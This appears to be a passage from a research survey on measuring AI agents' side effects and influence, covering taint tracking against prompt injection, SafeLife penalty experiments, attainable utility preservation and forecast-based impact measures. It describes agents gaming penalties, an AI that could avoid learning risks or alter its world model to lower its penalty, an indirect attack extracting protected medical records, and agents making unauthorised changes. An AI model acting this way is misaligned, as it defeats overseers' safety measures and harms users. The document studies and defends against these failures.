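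*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in software from 2,103 groups of related code repositories. Only 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so the cautious rule was right about most inputs, and even a perfect filter would leave most labels in place.

It is also difficult to tell which inputs a model used. Removing an input may leave the output unchanged even if the model used it, because the same information may appear elsewhere in the prompt. This removal test ranked an input above an irrelevant passage 93–97% of the time, but when the researchers added two more copies of the input, the rate fell to 54–69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

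Testing small changes to an input fails in a different way. When a model gives one answer a probability near 1, a slight change to the input barely changes that probability, even if the input determined the answer. Similarly, Pam's button electrocutes Vic whether she presses it gently or firmly.

Sightline instead uses attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text. Xu and colleagues prove that in standard models, a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention, but that weak attention doesn't rule out a decisive influence. The tool therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used an input, and the researchers choose a cut-off that keeps the average rate of missed influences below a set limit.

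In a test on attacked AgentDojo tasks, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real influences in an average run, within the set limit of 5%. A policy that blocked consequential actions based on untrusted data still stopped all 34 attacks. However, the limit holds only if later cases resemble the examples.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the method for calculating the grades should be chosen carefully, because several plausible measures of influence are close to zero for inputs that determined the output.

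### Following meaning across sessions

*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, which looks for influence in records of an agent's past actions. It searches the agent's tool calls for copied text, then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the suspicious text. It also saves labels alongside the agent's memories, so it can connect a stored document with a report written several days later.

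The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained real influence. It missed 13 cases and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928. A version of FIDES missed 92 cases and raised 106 false alarms, many of them because it treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence. Its F1 score was 0.522. The test favours NeuroTaint because its developers designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence it detects. On two existing benchmarks that measure unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

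Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased several times or retrieved from memory much later. NeuroTaint also replaces suspicious sources one at a time, so it would probably miss cases where either of two sources was enough to cause the action. It works from finished records, so it can't stop the agent from sending a harmful email, only explain it afterward.

### Declassification by a separate checker

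If a label is correct but too restrictive, the system needs a way to lower it. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, present FlowSeal, which protects personal records held by an assistant. Once the assistant has read a protected record, everything it writes carries a restrictive label. Without an exception, the assistant couldn't even send a lunch invitation to an unfamiliar contact.

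FlowSeal allows a message to such a contact if a separate language model finds nothing in it derived from the protected records. The checker receives only those records and the proposed message, so an attacker can't mislead it through the assistant's conversation. Ordinary program code runs the check whenever the assistant tries to write or share something, even if the assistant doesn't recognise the request as a privacy matter.

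This helps against attacks that don't involve copying secrets. In one, the attacker gives the assistant a list of real and invented medical details and asks it to delete the incorrect ones. The assistant writes nothing secret, but the attacker can tell which details are real from the entries that remain. In a test with live email and document services, this attack obtained 34.7% of the protected items from an assistant with an existing defence and none from one with FlowSeal.

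Across all the tests, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Most of the restrictions from label creep can therefore be lifted with only a small increase in leaks, at least against these attacks. FlowSeal's formal guarantee holds only if the checker makes no mistakes, and the researchers did not try to defend against hidden instructions that take over the assistant.

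### Blocking a flow and scoring an effect

Information-flow control stops particular data, such as an untrusted email, from reaching certain tools, while a penalty on footprint size counts all the agent's effects, however trustworthy its instructions. An agent could misread a trusted request and delete all its owner's photographs without violating any rule about labels.

The remedies for label creep therefore don't transfer directly to side effects. Hiding an email in a variable stops it from influencing the planner, but doesn't change how the message the agent sends affects its recipient. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain a hidden instruction, but it can determine whether an agent sells its owner's house. FlowSeal's checker can compare a message with a known set of protected records, but a checker for side effects would have no such set and would have to determine which changes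 to the world matter.

Gregory and colleagues' utility loss would also be a poor score for an agent to minimise, because it is a share of all calls. An agent that makes 10 of its 20 calls with a high label has a utility loss of 50%. If it adds 20 trivial low-label calls, the loss falls to 25%, although the effects of the original calls remain.

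## Side-effect penalties tested in a cellular automaton

Researchers have used SafeLife, a small simulated world with chaotic regions, to test what an agent learns to do when its side effects reduce its reward. Logs and labels that track how far marks spread can't show this. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced SafeLife in *SafeLife 1.0*. The main experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and their agents are small neural networks that learn by trial and error, not language models.

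### The rules of the game

SafeLife extends Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which all the cells on a grid update together according to fixed rules. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, including diagonal ones. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. Some patterns, such as a square of four living cells, never change. Others repeat, travel across the grid or grow chaotically.

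The agent walks around this grid and can create or destroy a living cell next to it. In creation tasks, it earns three points for each living cell it adds in a goal area. In removal tasks, it earns one point for each red cell it destroys. It then earns one more point for leaving through an exit. The test boards measure 26 by 26 cells and wrap around, so an agent that walks off the right edge reappears on the left.

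Most boards also contain green patterns, which are often fragile. The agent gains and loses nothing by breaking them, so Wainwright and Eckersley measure safety by the damage done to them. Some boards have spawners, which randomly create yellow living cells beside them at every step. The resulting yellow pattern is chaotic but robust, and it soon re-forms if the agent walks through it.

In one test, the agent can reach the exit through either a green pattern or a yellow one. Walking through the yellow pattern changes how that pattern evolves, so at any given moment many of its cells would differ from what they would have been. Breaking the green pattern may change only a few cells, but permanently. A penalty on the size of the difference set could therefore lead the agent through the green pattern, when a safe agent should take the yellow route.

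### Colour as a taint rule with a threshold

When a cell comes to life, it inherits the majority colour of its parents, the three living neighbours that produced it. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that colours can show which cells the agent created and which were already there. Colour therefore works like a taint mark that passes on only if at least two of the three parents have it, whereas under the usual taint rule one marked parent is enough.

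The threshold slows the spread of the agent's colour, but it also hides real effects. Suppose the agent puts a grey cell against one side of a green block and moves away:

1. Two of the block's cells now have four living neighbours, so they die. Two new cells appear nearby, each with two green parents and one grey one, so both are green.
2. Two more green cells die, which leaves two green cells and the grey one.
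3. Those three produce another green cell, and two of them die, including the grey one.
4. The last two cells die.

The agent has destroyed the whole block, yet its colour never passed to another cell. SafeLife also freezes the cells around the agent, so this sequence begins only once the agent is out of the way. The colours don't show the damage because a dead cell has no colour to inspect, just as a simple tracker misses a branch that writes nothing.

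A rule that marks every neighbour of a marked cell has the opposite fault. As on the grid described earlier, its marks fill a 26 by 26 board in 13 steps. The starting point doesn't matter because this board wraps. Suppose the agent removes one cell from the block instead of adding one. The missing cell has three living neighbours, so it comes back to life one step after the agent moves away. This restores the block, but the marks keep spreading until they fill the board.

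Agents without a penalty took an average of 69 steps to finish a removal task on a static board. A footprint-size penalty based on this rule would usually reach its maximum well before the agent finished, whichever cells it had touched.

### Comparing averages over 1,000 states

On a board with spawners, there is no single answer to what the board would have looked like without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare two collections of states. If an episode lasts t steps, they run a copy of the starting board for t steps without the agent and record the next 1,000 states. They also let the agent's final board continue for 1,000 steps. For each type of cell and each position x, they then calculate an average density:

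ρ(x) = (number of states with that type of cell at x) / 1,000.

The side-effect score is the earth-mover distance between the two density maps, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving, creating or removing density. Moving one unit of density by m squares, counted horizontally and vertically, adds tanh(m/5) to the score, or about 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and 0.96 for ten. Creating or removing a unit adds 1. Destroying a four-cell block therefore adds 4, while shifting it by one square adds about 0.8.

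Averaging removes most of the effect of chaos. Suppose a cell in the yellow region is alive 30% of the time. Two unrelated snapshots of it would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so a count of differing cells would be high after any disturbance. But the cell's density over 1,000 states would be close to 0.3 whether or not the agent had walked past.

The averages still contain noise, except on boards without random elements. When a board has spawners, two samples of 1,000 states differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, even if the agent touches none of them. If about 40 yellow cells are alive on average, the noise is about 4, as much as the loss of a green block. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states.

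The scores for agents trained without a penalty suggest that the measure works as intended. On boards with spawners, their damage to yellow patterns was 0.09 of the maximum, no more than the noise floor, while their damage to green patterns was 0.27 to 0.28. Each colour has its own score, so random yellow cells don't affect the green score.

That separation depends on knowing which colour is fragile. Wainwright and Eckersley use the measure only for testing, and say it would be cheating to penalise an agent in training specifically for touching green cells. The method also needs a complete simulation of the world, and it relies on the successive states of a single run being representative of everything that could have happened. This is reasonable for a small board that settles down or keeps churning in the same way, but it would fail for a one-off event such as the close election in Armstrong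 and Levinstein's breakfast example.

### Penalising change from the starting state

Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a much simpler penalty. The agent lost λ points for every cell that changed from its starting state and got them back if the cell returned to that state. On a board where nothing moves by itself, every cell would have stayed in its starting state without the agent, so this penalty counts the difference set. On a board with spawners, the penalty also counts new yellow cells that the agent did not cause.

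The table shows the results for removal tasks, with every score as a share of its maximum.

| λ | Static board: task completed | Static board: green damage | Spawners: task completed | Spawners: green damage | Spawners: yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

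On static boards, the penalty reduced damage at a moderate cost. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that λ = 1 gave a good balance, although safety was still poor. A scoring formula in Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* makes the trade-off explicit:

score = 75 × (task completed) + 25 × (1 − steps/1,000) − 200 × (side effects).

By this formula, the removal agent on static boards would score about 26 without a penalty and 36 with λ = 1. A good score is in the low to mid 90s. An agent that stands still for 1,000 steps gets zero, and every version of the agent in the creation task would score below that.

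With spawners, a penalty of λ = 0.5 increased damage to yellow cells tenfold and lengthened the average episode from 131 steps to 988. The agent could recover points by destroying yellow cells as they appeared, because this returned the board to its starting state. The agent in Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant had the same incentive. At λ = 1.5, the agent with spawners did almost nothing.

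### Preserving the ability to reach other goals

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a penalty that doesn't count changed cells at all. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. It is the kind of penalty that the post *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposed. The agent's reward becomes

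R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The designers choose N auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could get from goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalizes the agent for gaining the ability to achieve other goals as well as for losing it.

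Turner and colleagues prove that changes the agent can easily reverse cost little. Suppose the agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and each auxiliary reward is between 0 and 1. If a reward loses 3% of its value for each step of delay, as in their experiments, the best attainable total for any goal differs between the two states by at most

(1 − 0.97^k) / 0.03.

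This is 1 when k = 1 and about 8.8 when k = 10, while the largest possible total is about 33. Pushing a crate that the agent can soon push back therefore gets a small penalty, while wedging it into a corner may get a large one. A count of changed cells could be the same in both cases. But in a chaotic region, the agent can rarely restore the exact earlier state, so this guarantee doesn't apply. AUP can still give a low penalty there, but only if the auxiliary goals don't depend on the details that chaos changes.

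Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goal automatically rather than choosing a meaningful one. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, and another 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, as λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

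The researchers compared five kinds of agent: two trained by different standard methods without a penalty, one with AUP, one with AUP and a cruder auxiliary goal, and one with a penalty for change from the starting state. Most training runs lasted five million steps. Each task had four sets of eight randomly generated boards. The researchers trained each kind of agent five times on each of three sets and three times on the fourth, for a total of 18 runs per task. They left out the fourth set for one of the unpenalised agents.

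The next table compares the two main penalties with the unpenalised agent trained by the same method.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP | Penalty for change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, static and easier | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Removal, static | About the same | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
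| Creation, static with more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Creation, with spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

On static boards, penalizing the number of changed cells often protected the green patterns better than AUP did. When spawners were present, AUP did better. It reduced side effects by 61% and finished its episodes in two-thirds of the time, while the agent with the simpler penalty wandered erratically.

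The AUP penalty increased the reward, which was possible only because trained agents are far from perfect. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also guides learning, though they did not establish how.

These results call for caution because the researchers tested each agent on the same boards it had trained on, and AUP's performance varied between the four sets. In a separate experiment with a new board for every episode, one version of AUP still reduced side effects without lowering the reward, but only on the easiest task. Performance also got worse with four or eight auxiliary goals, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in earlier, smaller worlds. The weight still mattered, since the agent became more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the cruder version of AUP performed with spawners.

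### Natural change as a confound

The failure of this change-counting penalty on the chaotic boards with spawners may not be evidence of taint saturation, because it also penalized the agent for yellow cells that would have appeared anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley report that the penalty produced large losses soon after an episode began and that its apparent randomness drowned out the reward for the task. The agent might have learned just as badly if its own actions had affected only a few cells.

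AUP also differs from the simpler penalty in more than its baseline. It measures a different quantity, uses a smaller weight that rises gradually, and adds a million steps of learning about the auxiliary goal. We can't tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered. A cleaner test would run each board with and without the agent's actions, using the same random draws for the spawners. Some agents would be penalized for every cell that differed, and others for differences in average density. If only the first group failed, saturation would be a much more likely explanation.

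In a follow-up experiment, the simpler penalty didn't always fail. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a separate agent only to avoid side effects, then penalised the task agent for choosing differently from it. For comparison, they also trained agents with the simpler penalty from *SafeLife 1.0*, at a weight of 0.3. They tested all the agents on 100 boards not used in training. On boards that changed by themselves, agents with the simpler penalty failed at the removal task, doing very little. In the creation task, they did about as well as agents trained with some versions of the new method.

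This differs from Turner and colleagues' result, perhaps because they used a higher penalty weight. In Wainwright and Eckersley's creation tests with spawners, the share of the task completed fell gradually as the weight λ increased, from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.39 at λ = 0.5 and 0.03 at λ = 1.5.

Miret and colleagues also trained safe agents only on static boards, where every change comes from the agent, and used them to guide task agents on changing boards. The guided agents solved the removal task, where the simpler penalty had failed. This fits the idea that natural change was corrupting the training signal, but that can't be the whole explanation, because safe agents trained directly on the changing boards also worked.

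### Tests with language-model agents

Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* invited other researchers to compete on the benchmark, but there seem to have been few new SafeLife experiments since 2020. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reprints the earlier comparison with the same figures. More recent work on side effects mostly uses simpler worlds or office software, where a small disturbance doesn't grow as it does in the Game of Life.

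*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a 6 by 6 grid with one box. Pushing the box straight into a corner earns 45 points but carries a hidden penalty of 10, while the safe detour earns 43. The agent has to discover the danger from experience. Because only one side effect is possible, the grid tests whether the agent can learn to avoid it, but not whether a side-effect penalty still works when effects spread.

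The closest successor to AUP is the self-adjusting penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. AUP requires the agent to learn how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal, which is difficult for a language model working in an open-ended setting. The newer method replaces those estimates with scores from any set of overseers:

penalty = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is overseer i's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. After each step, the weight rises if the agent caused harm and falls if it didn't, at rates that hold the long-run average of harm to a chosen limit.

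The researchers tried this in a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for concerns such as harm and honesty. Without a penalty, the violation rate was 21.5% and the average reward was 54.0. With a limit of 15%, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. Always taking the default action gave no violations and a reward of 35.0.

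An agent can keep violations below a limit even if the penalty doesn't separate good actions from bad ones. If every action except the default received the same penalty, as in a saturated world, the agent would switch between the default and what it would have done without a penalty, and it could meet the limit by choosing the default often enough. A rough calculation suggests that this switching would give a reward of about 46 at a violation rate of 12.7%. The observed reward of 55.5 is better, but individual runs varied by about 7.6. With limits of 5% and 10%, the rewards were 39.5 and 49.0, close to the 40 and 45 expected from switching. The overseers' scores may have helped the agent choose, but the evidence is weak.

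Other recent tests measure side effects without training agents to avoid them. *ClashBench* (2026) asks whether agents complete a task by interfering with useful work on the same machine. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorised, and the side effects are

(changes the agent made) − (changes it was allowed to make).

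If a user asks for a reply to a customer's email, for instance, a comment on a linked support ticket counts as a side effect. The test needs no baseline, because it doesn't compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. The marks can't saturate, because they cover only the changes the agent made directly. If an unwanted email leads its recipient to cancel a contract, the test counts the email but not the cancellation.

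Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. Without those requests, the 12.8% falls to 4.1%. Models with similar success rates also differed widely, with DeepSeek V3.2 making unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

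The rate was 21–22% in tasks where the target was part of a series or thread, or had related records in another program, and 9–11% in the other tasks. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the links may not be the cause of the higher rate. Still, the result suggests that side effects are more common in connected systems, even when the count includes only what the agent did directly.

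## Measuring how much influence instead of how many things

In the office tests, an unwanted email counts as a side effect, but the contract its recipient then cancels doesn't. A measure that includes such indirect effects has to grade them, because if it only counts them, nearly everything will again count as affected. Lewis's degrees of influence are one way to grade effects, but they don't produce the single number that a penalty requires.

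In one test case for side-effect penalties, an AI has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or start an ice age, which cools the building more efficiently. The atmosphere is chaotic, so either way of cooling eventually changes the position of every air molecule.

Suppose the task scores are 0 for doing nothing, 9 for normal cooling and 10 for the ice age. A count of disturbed molecules gives both ways of cooling the same penalty, and so does the total distance the molecules move. With equal penalties, the AI either does nothing or starts the ice age, depending on the weight μ. It cools the building normally only if the measure gives the ice age a much larger effect than normal cooling.

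### Comparing forecasts instead of outcomes

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by a long list of large-scale variables, V, and ignoring any difference that leaves the whole list unchanged. This is a form of coarse-graining. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They then compare a forecast for a world where the AI is switched on (X) with one for a world where it isn't (¬X). The penalty is the largest difference in probability:

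R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|.

If either event were certain, one of the forecasts would be undefined, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the switch-on signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing.

Comparing probabilities removes most of the effects of chaos. Large-scale variables aren't enough on their own, since chaos can also affect something as large as a hurricane. Suppose the chance of rain in Dhaka on a certain day next year is 30% whether or not the AI is on. If we could see both worlds, it would rain in only one of them 42% of the time, but the two forecasts are identical, so R is 0. Unpredictability makes individual outcomes differ more, but it reduces R because an AI that can't tell how its action will affect the rain makes the same forecast with or without that action. Armstrong and Levinstein expect this to help separate small, accidental effects from large,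 deliberate ones.

An ice age is different because the AI can predict it. The chance that the planet will be several degrees colder in 50 years might rise from almost 0 to almost 1. If R is 0.98 for the ice age and 0.01 for normal cooling, the AI cools the building normally for any μ between about 1.03 and 900.

To keep chaos from raising the measure, the agent has to average over outcomes before comparing the two worlds, as SafeLife's earth-mover score does with its density maps. *Low impact agency* restates the proposal for a simple decision model, but its example compares first and then averages, taking the expected value of the largest difference between the variables in the two worlds. With 20 places like Dhaka, and independent weather in each place and each world, at least one place would almost certainly have rain in only one of the worlds. The measure would then be close to its maximum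 for any action that disturbs the air.

### One variable at a time

Armstrong and Levinstein think it would take millions or even billions of variables to constrain a very capable AI. But their formula, taken literally, becomes less sensitive as variables are added, because it compares the probabilities of complete lists of values. With 100 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 50% chance of "yes", every complete list has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the AI makes one variable certain, such as "the planet is much colder", half of the lists become twice as likely and the rest become impossible. No list's probability changes by more than about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the AI receives almost no penalty for cooling the planet.

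Designers could instead compare each variable separately and use the largest change. In the same example, the probability of a colder planet rises from 50% to 100%, so R is 0.5. This version fits Armstrong and Levinstein's explanation, in which the variables form the walls of a box and the AI has to stay within all of them at once. Armstrong and Levinstein also allow "softer" versions of the maximum.

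Comparing each variable separately misses changes in how the variables are correlated. Suppose each of 100 cities has a 1% chance of a blackout on a given day, independently of the others. An AI could change this so that each day there is a 1% chance that all of them lose power and a 99% chance that none do. Every city's own probability is still 1%, so R is 0, even though the daily chance of a blackout in all 100 cities has risen from practically zero to 1%. A variable for the number of cities without power would reveal the change, but somebody has to think of adding it.

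Counting hurricanes has the same problem. Suppose the AI can cool the data centre by sending storms to industrial countries, which would then emit less greenhouse gas, without changing the total number of storms worldwide. The plan would get no penalty if the list of variables included only this total. Adding a variable for storms that reach populated coasts would make R high, because the AI expects its plan to work.

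### Choosing variables without listing human values

In this approach, variables may be useful even if nobody cares about them. Few people mind how fast Io rotates, but an AI that seized control of the solar system's resources might change it. Armstrong and Levinstein want variables so numerous and diverse that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. They accept that an AI that already controlled the world could set them all to their expected values, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

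Choosing what goes on the list still involves judgement. The AI's own electricity use can't be on it because it directly reveals whether the AI is on, but the whole country's can be if the AI's share is too small to notice.

Physics doesn't supply a suitable list either. *Low impact agency* describes an argument by Armstrong in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, and after a billion years the planets are in noticeably different places. In terms of displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison. If we multiply mass by distance, shifting the Earth by a thousandth of a millimetre counts about as much as moving every human body 12,000 kilometres. A shorter horizon would exclude the planets' later movements, and a lower weight for mass would make people count for more. But we would choose either because people matter more to us than orbits do, so the measure would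 again depend on human values.

This may be less of a setback than it seems, because an AI might not need to learn human values in full. *Low impact agency* argues that impact could be easier to learn than values, partly because the AI mainly needs accurate judgements about actions whose impact is below the acceptable limit, and overestimating impact is usually safer than underestimating it. People may also agree more about what is important than about what is good. In the paper's example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland had a large impact but disagree about whether it was desirable.

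To combine different people's judgements, *Low impact agency* suggests treating an action as having a large impact if anyone thinks it does. With many people, this could cause another kind of saturation. If each of 1,000 people independently objected to 1% of possible actions, more than 99.99% of actions would face at least one objection. A less strict rule would let the AI do more, but would have to specify whose objections can be ignored.

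Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures explicitly includes human interests. It takes a large set of utility functions, each scoring worlds by some possible standard, and calculates how much knowing that the AI is on changes the expected score. They suggest that the AI could choose a set likely to include what people care about. The expected score for harvests, for example, would change greatly with an ice age but barely with normal cooling.

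This measure also uses whichever other facts make the AI's presence most informative, so chaotic effects can again count as influence. Suppose a coin has already landed, and a storm forms if the coin shows heads and the AI is on, or tails and the AI is off. Learning whether the AI is on lets us predict the storm if we know how the coin landed, but is no help otherwise. A sufficiently detailed description of today's atmosphere could play the same role as the coin's result. The designers would therefore have to restrict which facts the measure can use, as well as the utility functions.

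### Allowing the intended effect

A measure that passes the data-centre test could still penalise the AI for keeping the building cool. Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is to compare only worlds in which the task has succeeded. For an AI that gives stock-market advice, its owners could announce a year later that the advice was good. If A is this announcement, the penalty becomes

R = max |P(V|X, A) − P(V|¬X, A)|.

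For the data centre, A could be an announcement that the building stayed cool all summer. The penalty then compares summers when the building stayed cool with the AI and summers when it stayed cool without the AI, perhaps because the weather was mild. Customers would be similarly satisfied in both, so the AI would have no reason to hide its success from them. An ice age would be far more likely with the AI, so it would still increase R.

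The announcement has to be reasonably likely without the AI. Otherwise, the second group contains only strange worlds, and a strange plan may look normal beside them. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the AI as a "probability pump" that raises the chance of an outcome that could have occurred anyway. In their example, the AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and a random choice would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the best.

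Armstrong and Levinstein also consider a broader exemption, which compares only worlds where the same message was sent, whatever it contained. The AI then has no reason to limit what the message does. If the message persuades a government to start an ice age, the penalty does not count the result, because the same message would have had the same effect if a random process had written it. They call this an unsafe output channel and say the message itself can still be very dangerous.

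### Close elections and unknown victims

An AI's forecasts depend on what it knows, so R does too. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example of the voter whose breakfast decides an election, if the AI can't predict how the meal will affect the vote, R is close to 0, as they would want. But suppose the AI knows that the voter would have eaten apricots and chosen Alice, and that biscuits will make him choose Bob. Alice's chance of winning then falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and R is close to its maximum.

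The researcher who compiled the data-centre test isn't sure the breakfast should count as low impact, because an agent that could influence many close calls might have too much power over important features of the world. Suppose an AI raises its favoured party's chance of winning from 50% to 60% in each of 100 independent districts. R is only 0.1 for each district, but the party's chance of winning more than half of them rises from 46% to 97%. A variable for the overall majority would give an R of about 0.51, five times the value for a single district.

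The same doubt is clearer in a variant of the breakfast case, where only the AI can cook a "mega-breakfast" that is better than any other meal and makes the voter switch candidates. Here the ordinary breakfast seems the safer choice, although the election is just as close. If that is right, the AI isn't excused just because other minor events could have swung the result.

Yudkowsky objects more generally that penalising only foreseeable effects seems to confuse the AI's picture of the world with the world itself. He asks whether an AI would be allowed to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Suppose the data centre's coolant would give each person in a town of 10,000 a 1% chance of dying within a month. No resident's chance of death changes by more than 0.01, so R is low if each variable is whether a particular resident dies. But the AI can foresee about 100 extra deaths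 in a month when there would normally be about 8. R is close to 1 if the variable is whether more than 50 people die.

R therefore misses the poisoning if the designers list only individual fates, but not if they include totals. The problem is harder when the AI doesn't know the coolant is toxic, because R is then 0 whichever variables the designers choose. An AI with perfect human values could make the same mistake, but it would want to find out whether the coolant was safe. An AI with a penalty based on its own forecasts could do better by not finding out, since the answer might increase the penalty on its preferred plan.

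The AI might also alter its own world model to lower the penalty. *Low impact agency* considers this incentive stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because changing the model would also help the agent achieve its real goals. The paper reports finding little research on this problem.

A weak world model causes a similar problem even if the AI can't alter it. People ignore butterfly effects because they can't predict them, so designers might calculate R with a model that can't predict them either. But if the AI plans with a better model, it can deliberately cause effects that the penalty treats as random. An AI able to redirect a storm, as Hakim and Agrawal did in simulation, might predict that its plan would raise the chance of a hurricane on a certain coast from 5% to 90%. The weaker model would still give 5% with or without the plan. Using the same model for planning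 and for the penalty would fix this, but the penalty would then depend on a model that the AI can change.

### How much evidence an effect leaves

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring impact by how easy it is to detect. If nobody could tell from today's evidence whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. They apply this idea to a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years after the AI is switched on. An ideal reasoner examines randomly chosen pieces of evidence from that slice until the evidence seen is more than ten times as likely if the AI was on as if it was off, or the reverse. The measure is ρ, the share of the evidence the reasoner needs to see.

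A larger share means a fainter trace. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula sets R equal to this share, so subtracting μR would reward the AI for leaving more evidence. A penalty would need to reverse the scale, for example by using 1 − ρ.

With that change, the measure can distinguish the two ways of cooling the data centre. Suppose the future contains a million independent temperature records. After an ice age, a single record may be enough to reach the factor of ten. If a milder change made each record 1.0001 times as likely with the AI as without it, the reasoner would need about 23,000 records, or 2.3% of the total. Normal cooling might never reach the factor of ten, since moving the molecules around doesn't change how likely any reading is.

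The formula is less reliable when one record is decisive, because it uses the expected ratio, an average that one extreme value can dominate. Suppose normal cooling leaves a single maintenance log that is a million times more likely if the AI was on, while everything else is uninformative. A sample with a share ρ of the evidence includes the log with probability ρ, so the expected ratio is about 1 + 1,000,000ρ, which passes ten when ρ is about 0.00001. The harmless log then makes normal cooling look almost as detectable as an ice age. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio or excluding such logs from the evidence would reduce this problem.

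The measure can also overlook very large effects that were already likely. If a war has a 50% chance without the AI, and the AI makes it certain, the AI has only doubled its probability. The war on its own therefore falls short of the factor of ten, even though the AI raised its probability by 50 percentage points. A different threshold would change which effects count, but someone would have to decide how large a shift in the risk of war is acceptable.

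All these comparisons have a similar gap when a second AI would cause the same outcome as the first. Suppose a second AI will start an ice age if the first one is off. The first can then start the ice age itself without a penalty, because the forecasts with and without it are the same. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that several AIs could jointly have a large impact even if none of them does individually. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but say that this patches one problem and doesn't show that no others remain.

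### Bits instead of marks in computer programs

Computer security has a way to measure how much information a source can pass to an output, as well as whether any can get there. *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity* (McCamant and Ernst, 2008) treats a program as a network of pipes, each able to carry a limited number of bits. The most information that can pass from the secret input to the public output depends on the narrowest set of pipes between them.

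This limit is a cautious estimate of the program's channel capacity, the amount of information an adversary could send through it by choosing the inputs freely. The table compares marks with channel capacity for several of the earlier examples.

| Result | What a cautious taint tracker does | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|
| `a ⊕ a`, where `a` has 8 bits | Marks the result | 0 bits |
| `fan`, which depends on whether the reading is above 30 | Marks the result | 1 bit |
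| 1,000 records reached through one of 100 keys | Marks all 1,000 records | At most 6.6 bits altogether |
| A copy of an 8-bit secret made by a counting loop | Marks the copy | 8 bits |

The third row shows why this measure resists saturation. The keystroke selects one of only 100 possibilities, so it carries at most 6.6 bits, no matter how many records are read. Ten marks may represent the same 6.6 bits as a thousand. The last row shows that the measure also includes information passed through branches, which Conflux misses.

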